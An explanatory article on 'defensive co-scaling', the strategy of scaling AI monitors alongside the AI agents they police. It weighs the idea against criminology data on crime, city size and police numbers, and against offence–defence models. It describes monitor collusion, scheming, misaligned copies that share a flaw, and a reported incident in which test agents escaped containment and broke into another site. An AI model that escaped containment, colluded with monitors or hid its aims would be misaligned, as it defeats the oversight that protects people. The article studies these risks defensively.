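# Defensive co-scaling: using AI systems to police other AI systems in proportion to their capability

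## What the strategy proposes and where it comes from

Defensive co-scaling is an AI safety strategy that increases the number and capability of AI monitors in step with the AI systems they watch. Supporters usually compare it to policing a growing city. More residents bring more crime, so the city hires more police, and once criminals drive cars, the police need cars too. The city does this without waiting for a way to raise only honest adults, and supporters take the same approach to AI. They expect some systems to go wrong whatever developers do, and they want enough capable monitors that the wrongdoing seldom grows into serious harm. "Defensive co-scaling" is a descriptive label, and supporters mostly speak of AI policing AI, or of checks and balances among AIs.

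A company might use five thousand AI agents to work on its invoices, customer complaints and software. An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for example by reading files, writing code and sending messages. The company's staff could never read everything the agents do in a day, so it has other AI systems read the logs. Each of these is a monitor, an AI system that checks the actions, outputs or reasoning of another AI system, called the monitored system, and can raise an alarm. If an agent assigned to speed up payments began copying passwords into a file of its own, the monitor could compare this with the agent's task and flag it, and a person or an automatic rule could then halt the agent.

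Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably does what its developers and users intend. The agent with the password file is misaligned because it pursues something they did not intend.

The chipmaker Nvidia released software for roughly this situation, the Open Agent Safety Platform, on September 28, 2026. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) describes its two main parts. OpenShell confines each agent to an isolated environment with limited access to files, tools and networks. Sentry runs outside that environment, monitors the agent continuously and, by Nvidia's account, can quarantine it within milliseconds if it tries to get out. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped a breach that became public in July 2026, in which agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where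 developers share AI models. Nvidia was judging its own product after the fact, and Hong points out that more security of this kind would also sell more chips.

Policing the limits of an agent's access covers only part of the problem, since an agent can do damage with permissions it properly holds. Nor can people list every forbidden act in advance. Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, relay one executive's comparison with a parent who forbids a teenager to leave at night by the doors, the garage or the windows, but doesn't think to forbid driving a bulldozer through the wall. A monitor that covers the whole problem has to recognise the bulldozer as a breach of the parent's wishes even though no rule mentions it. That takes judgement, so the strategy calls for capable AI systems as monitors in addition to filters and access restrictions.

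The usual way to compare the two sides is by computing power, or compute, meaning the amount of calculation that chips perform. With more compute, a developer can run more copies of an agent, let it reason longer at each step or use a larger model, and the same is true for monitors. A company that doubles its monitoring compute can check twice as many actions or check each one for twice as long. Compute is a rough measure, though, because a monitor that cannot understand a piece of code gains little from rereading it, and two systems that use equal compute may differ widely in skill.

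### The three premises

The case for the strategy rests on three claims:

1. Some AI systems will always misbehave.
2. The harm they do depends on their power relative to the power of the defenders.
3. Defenders can scale their monitors along with the systems they watch.

Each sounds plausible, and each is too loose to test as it stands.

The claim about misbehaviour uses the word "always", so it can be tested against evidence only if it is restated in terms of rates. Suppose 10,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and one action in a million does harm that nobody intended. The expected number of harmful actions is 10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or ten a day. Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, according to the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). At that rate, the agents would still cause harm about four times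 a week. Aviation also took fifty years to cut its death rate per kilometre roughly a hundredfold, and Barak doubts that AI developers will have anything like that long. So the premise holds in practice as long as the number of agents grows at least as fast as their error rate falls. It would fail if serious unintended actions disappeared while deployment kept expanding.

Bomey and Sabin write that in the autumn of 2026 researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic AI security incidents, while the public had heard of dozens. The number is less informative than it looks, because it is reported without the total number of actions the agents took and may include trivial incidents alongside grave ones. But it is too large for misbehaviour to be a handful of freak events.

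Industry leaders disagree about how much harm from AI the public should accept. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, argued in October 2026 that people will do far more good than harm with AI, and that society may need to live with some serious hacks and scams. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered that society should accept no cybersecurity incidents at all, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*. They disagree less about whether AI agents will try to misbehave. Huang held that stronger containment and monitoring would have prevented every incident so far, which assumes that agents do try to misbehave but denies that this has to result in harm.

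The premise also covers AI systems that do exactly what their users want. An agent that obeys a fraudster is well aligned with its user but a threat to everyone else. Barak accepts that someone could instruct an AI to do as much harm as possible. Better alignment offers no protection against that person, so AI systems would still need policing even if the training method were perfect.

The claim about relative power can be written mathematically. Let A be the attackers' effective resources, D the defenders' effective resources, and H(A, D) the expected harm. In its strong form, the premise is that H(A, D) = h(D/A), so only the ratio matters and doubling both sides' resources leaves the expected harm unchanged. If that is right, there is a safe ratio, the smallest ratio of defensive to hostile resources that still prevents serious harm, and it stays the same as AI improves. Researchers could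 test this by setting stronger attackers against equally strengthened defenders on the same simulated network and recording whether the damage changes. If damage rose while the ratio stayed the same, that would count against the premise. A single attack that succeeds against any amount of defence would refute it. In Barak's own model, safety lasts while compute used for defence outweighs compute used for attack. This weaker form allows the safe ratio to change, which makes it easier to justify but harder to plan with.

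Owners can buy more monitors, but the premise holds only if the extra monitors catch more misbehaviour. A direct test would plant known misbehaviour in the records of ordinary agents, measure the share that monitors catch as their budget rises, and then repeat the test with a more capable monitored system. A catch rate that levels off well below a safe level, whatever the budget, would refute the claim.

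Monitoring also adds cost. Bomey and Sabin quote an industry analyst who calls a monitor that runs beside a working agent "another inference workload that did not previously exist" (inference is the computing a model does in use rather than in training). Barak thinks monitoring could need more compute than the work it monitors. If so, a company would pay more than double for each task, and its competitors would have a reason to skimp on monitoring.

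Any proposal to scale defence has to account for limits besides money and the supply of chips. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first turned to American models, but their built-in restrictions on cybersecurity requests got in the way. It could not use Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, and used a Chinese model instead. Restrictions meant to stop attackers had kept the victim from using some of the best tools for its defence. Bomey and Sabin add that some security teams already cannot keep up with the changing threats or with the choice of products.

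### Where the idea comes from

The idea that artificial minds could keep one another in order predates today's AI systems. *Mind Children*, a Foresight Institute post on the future of machine intelligence, describes a reassuring prospect in which a great diversity of powerful minds compete under civil rules, "holding each other to account". The post credits the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* explored such a future nearly twenty years earlier, and names the science-fiction writer David Brin as another early advocate. It also includes the writer Michael Anissimov's objection that a huge range of possible minds might have no motive to care about a civil order, even if humans invited them into it.

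Brin brought the idea to a wide audience in 2023 with *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, published in WIRED. Brin argues that most experts picture future AI as the obedient property of a corporation, a blob that spreads everywhere, or one merged "skynet", and that all three lead to disaster. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) proposes separate AI individuals that gain by exposing one another's faults. The proposal is modeled on markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, where rivals under common rules keep cheating within bounds. Asked what happens if a very powerful AI cheats anyway, Brin grants that some will try and replies that at some point one must trust one's children. This doesn't answer Anissimov's objection, because Brin's scheme depends on AIs wanting what the rules offer.

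Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a version that depends less on the AIs' goals. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky borrows a story from the researcher Ajeya Cotra about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest and some are schemers, and the child cannot tell which. But the child may be able to get the applicants to criticise each other, and then would only have to check simple facts. In the AI equivalent, humans train AI systems for separate jobs, so that an auditor is rewarded for showing that another system's well-rated answer is misleading.

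Karnofsky's example is software security. A general-purpose AI with hidden aims might find a weakness in a program and keep quiet about it for later use. Developers could instead train several systems solely to find and patch weaknesses, and reward each for those the others overlooked. A system that holds one back loses its reward and cannot count on its rivals to miss the same flaw, so nobody has to trust any single system very far. Karnofsky names two ways this arrangement could fail. The auditors might serve their own unintended aims best by staying silent together, or the argument between two AIs might become too difficult for a human to referee. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* leaves open whether the child in the story could work out who is telling the truth.

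Barak, who was also working at OpenAI at the time, turned the subject to budgets in an essay of January 2025. He proposed constant compute allocation, which means always devoting a fixed share of computing power to safety research, monitoring and mitigation. The essay also explains why monitoring may achieve more than refusing. A person seeking dangerous help from a chatbot needs to get past a refusal only once, but has to escape a monitor's notice at every request. If a monitor catches 5 per cent of suspicious requests, and a plan takes 100 of them, the chance of getting through unseen is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, so it does not hold if the monitor has a blind spot for the whole plan and misses request after request.

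By March 2026 Barak thought part of the programme had arrived. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that people alone can no longer supervise AI reliably and at scale. Barak writes that models can take over some of the monitoring because they show no very significant scheming (hiding their aims from overseers) or collusion (a monitor and a monitored system acting together against the people they serve). Barak calls this "perhaps the most important piece of good news on AI safety" so far. As the title acknowledges, the graphs illustrate an expert's intuitions and are not based on data. Barak also warns that today's models can often identify the situation they are in, and that if they began scheming, researchers would struggle even to measure their alignment.

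The comparison with police has no clear originator, and its versions make different points. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* counts policing among the resources that keep criminals and rogue states in check. A forum comment, *Reasons other than directly getting value alignment from law*, uses "AI police" for whatever would enforce laws on AI agents. *Could a company overpower nations*, from the blog Planned Obsolescence, makes a point about equipment: "police need cars to catch criminals in cars". The version about a growing city concerns the number of police.

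### Two neighbouring ideas

A more familiar hope is to train one AI system so well that it needs no police. Brin's *Ah, the Unabomber…* asserts, without support, that attempts to program compulsory ethics into machines "will never work". Later evidence is more favorable to training. By Barak's account of early 2026, models had become more aligned as they became more capable, though not by enough to match the rising stakes. Defensive co-scaling does not depend on Brin being right. Good training leaves monitors with fewer cases to catch, and the monitors themselves need enough of it to do their job. But if training leaves a flaw in a system's character, a policed system still has to get past the monitors, whereas nothing else would stop a system whose character was the only safeguard.

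The two approaches also differ in how they would train AI systems. Barak would have the systems comply with detailed written specifications, as officials follow laws, and fall back on higher values only where the text has gaps. A monitor can check an action against a written rule much more easily than it can judge whether the action came from a love of humanity.

The other related proposal is a single guardian. Alexey Turchin, a writer on global risks, uses the phrase "AI police" for a worldwide surveillance state that runs on narrow AI (AI with a limited range of skills). It is meant to stop anyone from creating a self-improving superintelligence until somebody knows how to make one safe. The intelligence services of a nuclear superpower would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over all rivals, then extend control to everyone who might build such a system. Turchin intends this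 as a safer form of Ben Goertzel's earlier "AI Nanny" proposal, in which the guardian would itself be superintelligent and therefore hard to control.

Turchin's police watch people to stop dangerous AI from ever being created. Defensive co-scaling assumes that many powerful systems exist under many owners, and it can begin without a world-dominating power. Some of the surveillance problem remains, because monitors that read everything an agent does will also read what people tell it. Barak warns that AI embedded in all human dealings would make it much easier for governments to watch and control their populations.

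## What policing in growing cities shows

Larger cities have more crime in total. The comparison with AI depends on whether crime grows in proportion to population or faster, and on how much crime each extra police officer prevents. Researchers have studied both questions for decades, mostly using American data.

### Crime and city size

Urban scaling is the study of how the features of cities change with population. Its basic formula is

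Y = cN^b

where Y is some quantity, such as the number of crimes in a year, N is the population, c is a constant that sets the general level, and b is the exponent. If b equals 1, twice the population brings twice the crime. If b is above 1, crime more than doubles, which researchers call superlinear growth.

In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) estimated b for more than twenty features of cities. For serious crime in 287 American metropolitan areas in 2003, they found 1.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.18. Housing had an exponent of 1.00, since people need about as much of it everywhere, and petrol stations had 0.77, since large cities need fewer per resident. Crime scaled like wages (1.12), new AIDS cases (1.23) and patents (1.27), which all depend on contact between people.

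Suppose a city and its police force both grow tenfold. With b at 1.16, crime rises by a factor of 10^1.16, or about 14.5, so each officer has 45 per cent more crimes to deal with. Keeping the workload steady would take about 14.5 times as many officers. If the city and its force grew a thousandfold, each officer would face three times as many crimes. Cities take centuries to grow that much, if they ever do, but a company can go from five AI agents to five thousand as soon as it can pay for the computing.

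Later work suggests that 1.16 does not hold for every crime or country. *Modeling the origin of urban output scaling laws* (2017) split the American total into the FBI's seven categories and found that robbery grows faster than population, while rape grows almost in proportion to it. Oliveira (2020), in *More crime in cities?*, compared theft and burglary across 12 countries. Theft grew faster than population in nine of the eleven countries with data. For burglary, Oliveira could not rule out proportional growth in seven of ten countries, and in Canada burglary grew more slowly than population.

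The superlinear exponents for theft ranged from 1.10 to 1.67. In a city that grows tenfold, thefts per resident would rise by about a quarter at the low end and more than quadruple at the high end. The formula was a plausible fit for only about half of Oliveira's data sets. Findings on homicide also conflict. *Scaling laws in the dynamics of crime growth rate* (2013) reports a roughly proportional relationship across 528 Brazilian cities, but Oliveira cites other studies that found superlinear growth in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico.

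Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Official populations include only residents, although commuters also commit and suffer crimes. *Larger cities, more commuters, more crime?* (2025) added the number of inbound commuters to the formula and explained some of the variation in theft and burglary that population alone had not. Oliveira also warns that the exponent can change depending on where a researcher draws the city's boundary. Counting would be even harder for anyone estimating b for AI agents, because a thousand copies of one model that each run for a minute could count as one resident or a thousand.

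Oliveira reviews several of criminologists' explanations for why crime might grow faster than population. One is that crime results from contact between people, and opportunities for contact multiply faster than people do. In a rival version of this theory, friendly contacts multiply too, so crime should only keep pace with population. Other criminologists stress anonymity, which makes it harder for neighbours to restrain people, or the chance that a big city gives people with unusual interests to find each other.

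The argument from contact applies most readily to AI. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 increases the number of pairs about a hundredfold, from 4,950 to 499,500. Whether incidents grow in proportion to the number of agents or the number of pairs depends on how much the agents interact. The exponent should be near 1 for agents that each process invoices alone, but could be higher for agents that bargain, delegate and pass on instructions.

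Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, gives an example of harm that arises only from interactions between systems. Pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market independently learned to keep prices high, as a cartel would. A monitor assigned to any one of those algorithms might have seen only sensible price changes. So a growing population of agents may need monitors that watch the interactions between agents as well as each agent.

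### How many police cities employ

Cities do not keep police in fixed proportion to population. The magazine Governing averaged the staffing of 1,485 American city departments:

| City population | Officers per 10,000 residents |
|---|---|
| 25,000–50,000 | 17.0 |
| 50,000–100,000 | 16.1 |
| 100,000–200,000 | 15.9 |
| 200,000–500,000 | 18.7 |
| 500,000 and over | 24.3 |

Very small places are the exception to the upward trend. In 2004, according to the FBI, cities of 10,000 people or fewer had 33 officers per 10,000 residents, the most of any size group. This is probably because even a quiet town needs someone on duty at night.

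The largest cities in the table have 53 per cent more officers per resident than cities of 100,000 to 200,000. With an exponent of 1.16, crime per resident would rise by the same 53 per cent if a city grew about fourteenfold, for example from 150,000 people to a little over two million. By this rough measure, big American cities staff their police about in line with crime, and some staff them more heavily than that. This is a loose form of co-scaling, but it doesn't show that the extra officers make anyone safer, since cities with more crime have a reason to hire more police.

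The exponent compares different cities in the same year, so it cannot predict what will happen to one city over time. The number of police cannot predict this either. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021), updated in May 2026, reports 30.3 officers for every 1,000 serious crimes in the United States in 1980 and 107.0 in 2024. The number of officers nearly doubled in that time and serious crime fell by almost half, so the two contributed about equally to the change. There were 11 per cent fewer officers per resident in 2024 than in 2009, yet homicide had dropped to one of its lowest levels in decades. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found a similar pattern in the 50 largest departments, 33 of which had fewer officers per resident in 2016 than in 1997.

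A single safe ratio of police to crime would be hard to find in these figures, even if one existed. The ratio more than tripled while society changed in many other ways, so the totals don't show how much of the improvement the police caused. A developer who tracked only the number of monitors per agent would have the same problem. Incidents could fall because the monitors worked or because the newest agents were better behaved.

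Police budgets are a closer match to constant compute allocation, Barak's proposal to always devote a fixed share of computing power to safety. American state and local spending on police roughly tripled after inflation between 1977 and 2023, from $52.5 billion to $151.6 billion, but stayed at just over 3 per cent of those governments' total spending. The fixed share let police budgets grow with the economy, but it did not keep crime constant. Crime rose to a peak around 1990 and then fell a long way.

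### Whether more police reduce crime

Early studies that compared police numbers with crime found small effects, and sometimes found that more police went with more crime. Many economists blamed reverse causation, since cities may hire officers because they expect a crime wave. Chalfin and McCrary (2015), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, showed that errors in counting officers could account for much of the problem. The FBI's figures show New York losing about a quarter of its officers in 2003, down to 28,614, and hiring most of them back the next year, but the department's own records show 36,700 officers in 2003.

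Errors of that kind obscure the small real changes in a force's size from one year to the next. Chalfin and McCrary therefore used a second count of officers, collected separately by the Census Bureau, for 242 cities from 1960 to 2010. When both counts rose or fell together, the change was probably real, because two independent offices seldom make the same mistake. They used each count to correct the other, then compared yearly growth in police with yearly growth in crime, controlling for population and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year.

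They report the results as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in crime that goes with a 1 per cent increase in police.

| Type of crime | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Murder | −0.67 |
| Robbery | −0.56 |
| All violent crime | −0.34 |
| All property crime | −0.17 |

These are four or five times as large as the uncorrected estimates. The figure for murder is uncertain, with an interval from about −0.19 to −1.15, because murders are rare and their numbers fluctuate. Chalfin and McCrary calculate that in 2010 each extra dollar spent on police would have saved victims $1.63. Crudu and Moharir later repeated the analysis, extended the data to 2019 and found the results generally robust.

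Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, added a design that deals with reverse causation more directly. From 1994 the US Justice Department gave cities grants to hire officers. Once the researchers controlled for which departments had applied, the timing of the awards had little to do with local crime. They used the number of officers each grant paid for to predict the size of the force, and compared the results with those from the double-count method. The two methods imply that cities prevent one homicide a year for every 10 to 17 officers they add. At those rates, saving a life costs $1.3 million to $2.2 million, well below the $7 million or more at which economists commonly value one.

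This is good evidence that the number of police affects crime, and it supports the third premise of defensive co-scaling for human police. It also shows that relying on numbers is expensive. If the elasticity for violent crime stayed at −0.34 as the force grew, doubling the police would cut violent crime by 21 per cent, and halving violent crime would take nearly eight times as many officers. Each new officer would prevent less crime than the one before. However, Chalfin and McCrary assume such diminishing returns in their theory and did not measure them. The estimates also don't cover very large increases or very long periods. McCrary (2018) stresses that this research measures short-run effects, and that long-run effects are much harder to determine.

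A growing city can hire police in proportion to crime and still see crime per resident rise. If the city that grows tenfold, with an exponent of 1.16 and an elasticity of −0.34, hires 14.5 times as many officers, it restores the old number of officers per crime before the new hires have any effect. But 45 per cent more officers per resident cut crime by only about 12 per cent, leaving crime per resident 27 per cent higher than before the city grew. Returning to the old level would take about thirty times the original number of officers. These estimates are rough because they combine an exponent for all serious crime with an elasticity for violent crime, and because big cities already had more police when researchers measured the exponent. Still, they suggest that a developer who raises monitoring only in proportion to incidents could see the rate of harm rise.

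The benefit of adding officers also depends on what they do. Chalfin and McCrary assume that departments carry on as usual, and they expect better results where new officers go to the places and problems that produce most crime. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues found that in cities with large Black populations, bigger forces did less to reduce homicides of Black residents, and perhaps nothing, while making even more arrests for minor offences such as loitering and disorderly conduct. Across all the cities, each new officer led to between 7 and 22 extra arrests of that kind a year. AI monitors could go wrong in a similar way if extra computing power mainly produced alarms about trivial breaches, which people would then have to sort through.

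### Deterrence and punishment

The standard economic account of why police reduce crime comes from a 1968 paper by Gary Becker. A would-be offender weighs the gain from a crime against the expected penalty, which is the probability of getting caught times the punishment. Suppose a thief could take $1,000 and faces a 10 per cent chance of a $5,000 fine. The expected penalty is $500, so the theft pays. If extra police raise the chance to 25 per cent, the expected penalty becomes $1,250 and the theft no longer pays. A court could get the same result at the original 10 per cent chance by raising the fine to $12,500.

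Evidence from American cities suggests that police reduce crime mainly by deterrence. They can also reduce it by incapacitation, since a burglar in prison cannot break into houses. But Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues found that arrests for serious crimes fell by 1.0 to 1.6 a year for each added officer, and the crimes themselves fell too. If larger forces worked mainly by locking up more offenders, those arrests should have risen.

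Deterrence also explains how police limit crime even though they fail to catch many offenders. Victims in the United States reported 48 per cent of violent crimes and 31 per cent of property crimes to the police in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, and police cleared 61 per cent of homicides, usually by an arrest. The risk of being caught still deters many would-be offenders.

Whether deterrence would work on an AI system depends on the system's goals. A penalty deters only an offender that foresees it and would be worse off by its own standards. Shutdown might deter a system with a long-term goal, because it would stop the system from pursuing that goal. It wouldn't deter a system that aims only to finish its current task and will stop running afterwards anyway.

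Copying weakens the threat further. If a thousand copies share a goal and the operator shuts down only the one that a monitor caught, the other 999 can still pursue it. The operator could instead shut down all thousand. No court would jail a thousand people for what one of them did, but a developer can withdraw a model overnight if it is willing to lose the useful work of the other copies.

Retraining is the closest thing to ordinary punishment, but it is more like compulsory rehabilitation than a fine because it changes the system's later behaviour directly, whether or not the system predicted the retraining. Developers can retrain only against misconduct they know about. If monitors catch clumsy misconduct but miss careful misconduct, retraining may leave the careful kind unchanged or even encourage it.

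Campedelli also questions how well criminology's theories of learning apply to AI agents. According to these theories, people learn crime from those around them through imitation and reward. AI agents may also pick up bad habits from each other, but they have no guilt or empathy to slow them, and imitation could spread among them at a speed and scale unknown among humans. Campedelli adds that machine learning is a statistical process, and that it is far from settled how much of a theory about human intentions can apply to it.

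If deterrence fails, a monitor prevents only the harm that it interrupts. If a fleet of agents attempts ten harmful actions a day, a monitor that stops 90 per cent of them still lets one through every day. In a city, a 90 per cent chance of arrest would deter most people. AI monitors therefore probably need a much higher catch rate than human police to achieve the same safety, and the elasticities measured in cities should not be applied to them. Monitors do have an advantage over police, who mostly hear about crimes afterwards, if at all. Software can record everything an agent does, and a monitor can read that record and block an action before it takes effect.

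### Where the comparison breaks down

Campedelli takes the idea of AI police seriously, while calling it "admittedly provocative". Campedelli suggests policing agents that would watch other agents in real time and step in when their behaviour crossed a set risk threshold. Antivirus software already does something like this, detecting and disabling malicious programs faster than a person could. Campedelli's main worries are that developers often cannot say what normal behaviour looks like in an opaque system, and that the policing agents could become tools of surveillance. Campedelli also doubts that the institutions built to fight cybercrime will be enough.

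The analogy supports some fairly general claims. More activity creates more chances for harm, more guardians can reduce it, and guardians have to grow at least as fast as the trouble they deal with. Four differences between policing cities and policing AI systems limit what else the analogy can support.

Most citizens obey the law without a police officer in sight, guided by conscience, family and neighbours. A typical city in Chalfin and McCrary's data employs about 250 officers per 100,000 people, or one for every 400 residents, and many of those officers are off duty at any moment. Barak, by contrast, thinks that monitoring an AI system might take more computing power than the system's own work. Cities can afford their police because so few residents need policing, and monitoring AI agents would take much less computing power if alignment gave most of them something comparable to a conscience.

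Criminals are also rarely more capable than the whole police force. A clever murderer may outwit one detective, but will seldom know more than all the detectives, laboratory scientists and informants a city can bring to a case. An AI system, however, could be better at writing software than every monitor assigned to it. Adding monitors of the same ability might then help no more than assigning a hundred officers to read a suspect's letters in a language none of them knows.

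AI systems also differ from a city's residents in that they can be copied. New residents arrive one at a time, with different histories, and a city has years to notice that crime is rising. A new AI model can have a million copies at work within weeks, all with the same flaw, and monitors built from the same model may share it. Copying also helps defenders, because a company that wants twice as many monitors needs only the chips to run them. Police forces have to recruit. Large American forces struggled to replace the officers they lost after 2019, and Jeff Asher calculates in *New FBI Data Shows Large Police Departments Are Growing Again* that the 15 largest were still nearly 10 per cent smaller in 2025.

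Finally, cities survive their crimes, so people can judge a city's safety by its crime rate. A city of ten million with the same murder rate as a city of one million counts as equally safe, although it has ten times as many murders. But the rate doesn't make sense as a measure of safety when a single event could ruin the whole city. Suppose every million AI agents brought a 1 per cent chance per year of such an event, and monitoring grew in proportion to the number of agents, keeping that rate constant. With one million agents, the yearly risk would be 1 per cent. With a hundred million, if the risks were independent, it would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. For the worst harms, monitoring per agent therefore has to increase as the number of agents grows.

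## When defenders can outweigh attackers

A world full of capable AI systems can survive some attacks, as a city survives some murders, but it has to prevent any attack from which it could not recover. Boaz Barak argues that this is possible, even if some of those systems are superintelligent and hostile, provided that defenders have far more resources than attackers. The resource advantage they need varies enormously between kinds of attack, and nobody has measured it for the worst kinds.

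### The argument from relative power

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its relative power, using North Korea as an example. By the estimates Barak cites, the country has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and probably chemical and biological weapons too. Two hundred years ago, when its rivals would have been far weaker, a state with that arsenal might have ruled the world. Today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per person.

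Barak applies this to AI by treating intelligence as roughly proportional to compute and dividing the world's compute into three uses. Attackers use some of it to do harm, defenders use some to keep people safe, and everyone else uses the rest for neutral, profit-driven work. In his view, order holds today because police forces, armies and other defenders have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI makes each unit of resources go further for both sides, so the same balance can continue as long as defenders keep their lead.

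The condition for safety is

D/A > k

where D and A are again the defenders' and attackers' resources and k is the safe ratio. Suppose defenders control 10 per cent of all compute, attackers control 0.1 per cent and neutral users have the remaining 89.9 per cent. Defenders then outweigh attackers by 100 to 1. If k is 20 for some kind of attack, they have five times what they need. If k is 300, they fall short, and would have to raise their own share to 30 per cent or push the attackers' share below 0.033 per cent.

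Because A is so small, even a small absolute increase in it would greatly reduce D/A. Most of the compute in this example runs ordinary commercial systems, and many of those could be copies of one model. If a shared flaw turned systems with 5 per cent of all compute hostile at once, D/A would fall from 100 to about 2, even with D unchanged. A misaligned monitor would lower the ratio in two ways, by reducing D and increasing A.

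Barak expects damage to follow an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve as an attacker's effort grows. Small efforts do almost no damage, larger ones do rapidly increasing damage, and the curve then flattens because the last survivors are the hardest to reach. A change in the offence–defence balance stretches or squeezes the curve along the effort axis, but Barak thinks killing everyone would still be extremely hard. Barak adds that very large attacks may take more effort per victim, since terrorists find it much harder to kill a thousand people in one attack than in many small ones.

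Barak also posted *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* on the online forum LessWrong, where the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned this evidence. He suggested that terrorists may see little further benefit in killing more people, in which case the rarity of huge attacks is weak evidence that they are difficult. Barak guessed that killing 99 per cent of the population would be at least ten times as hard as killing 90 per cent, while Greenblatt guessed it would be about twice as hard.

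The two guesses, neither of which comes from data, imply very different curves. Let d be the share of people an attack kills, and suppose that d/(1 − d) rises as a power of the attacker's effort, which gives a common S-shaped curve. An attacker that can kill 10 per cent of people would then need about 68 times as much effort to kill 90 per cent on Barak's figure, but only about 3.6 times as much on Greenblatt's. On Greenblatt's curve, a modest increase in the attacker's resources could turn a terrible but survivable attack into a near-total one.

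Barak also doubts that attackers are short of intelligence. Before Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and the attack on Israel of October 7, 2023, defenders could have gained the most from better intelligence, meaning both information and reasoning ability. Better reasoning might even have dissuaded the attackers, because such attacks usually failed to advance their aims. This is plausible for people who misjudge their own interests. But a highly capable misaligned system would skip attacks that were bound to fail and save its effort for one that could succeed, so defenders might face fewer attacks, and a larger share of them might succeed.

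### How the safe ratio changes with spending

Barak accepts that k could change because AI may not help attackers and defenders equally. It could also change simply because both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that strategists often overlook this. One standard definition treats the offence–defence balance as a fixed ratio, so if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, $6 million will overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this assumes a particular form of conflict, and that the assumption often fails.

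They begin with a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments. They then choose a level of success, S*, and find the smallest investment that would achieve it. The offence–defence balance is the defender's investment divided by that amount:

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

If S* is the point at which harm becomes serious, R(D) is the safe ratio k, but it now depends on D. Growth in spending favours the attacker if R rises with D and the defender if R falls.

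Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a wall. A defender that can afford to wall off only half of its border gains little, because the attacker goes through the gap, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line, a string of forts along part of its eastern border, did not extend to the frontier with Belgium, and the German plan of 1940 took advantage of the gap. Cost was a significant reason for leaving it open. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible that France would have done better if both it and Germany had spent twice as much.

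"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" models ground invasions and cyberattacks through unknown software flaws. In both models, growth in spending favours attackers at first and defenders later. Early investment helps attackers find and use gaps in the defence. Beyond some level, defenders cover nearly everything and attackers run out of gaps.

A simplified example shows how this affects k. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. For either side, one unit of effort finds 90 per cent of the flaws and two units find 99 per cent. If attackers find a share p and defenders find a share q, attackers can expect to have 100 × p × (1 − q) flaws they can still exploit. In this example, serious harm follows if that number exceeds one.

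With one unit of effort, defenders fix 90 flaws and leave 10. The attackers must then find no more than a tenth of the flaws, which takes them 0.046 units, so k is 1 ÷ 0.046, or about 22. The same calculation for other levels of effort gives:

| Defenders' effort | Share of flaws fixed | Safe ratio k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 18 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 36 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 22 |
| 1.5 | 97% | 9 |
| 2.0 | 99% | 0 |

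When defenders quadruple their effort from 0.1 to 0.4 units, they only halve the remaining flaws, from 79 to 40. They can tolerate only twice as much effort from attackers, so k doubles. At two units, defenders leave a single flaw, so attackers can't expect to hold more than one, however long they search.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI to affect security partly by increasing the number of flaws that each side can find. A developer that starts from a low level and expands its monitoring in step with its agents could therefore become less safe at first and safer later. The length of the dangerous period depends on how much there is to cover. In software, defenders may never reach full coverage if AI systems write new, flawed code faster than defenders can check it.

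Some kinds of attack may never reach the stage that favours defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defence against drone swarms might meet the conditions for it but that missile defence probably does not. That weakens Barak's example of North Korea. Other countries cannot count on shooting down every North Korean warhead, so they rely largely on the threat of retaliation, which works only because North Korea's rulers want to survive. The example shows that much stronger states can deter a weaker one, but not that they could stop its attack, and a misaligned AI system might not fear retaliation.

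### Many threats and one budget

One LessWrong commenter accepted that relative power matters but thought Barak had overlooked the number of threats. Superintelligent AI might bring a century of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal inventions. Aligned systems would have to find a defence against each in time, because misaligned systems would need only one of these inventions to work. The commenter noted that humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with some very close calls.

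If defenders had a 95 per cent chance of coping with each of ten such inventions, and the outcomes were independent, their chance of coping with all ten would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. This is probably too pessimistic, because defenders strong enough to handle one invention are more likely to be strong enough for the next. Successes should therefore tend to cluster. Failures should too, but that helps little if a civilisation cannot recover from the first one.

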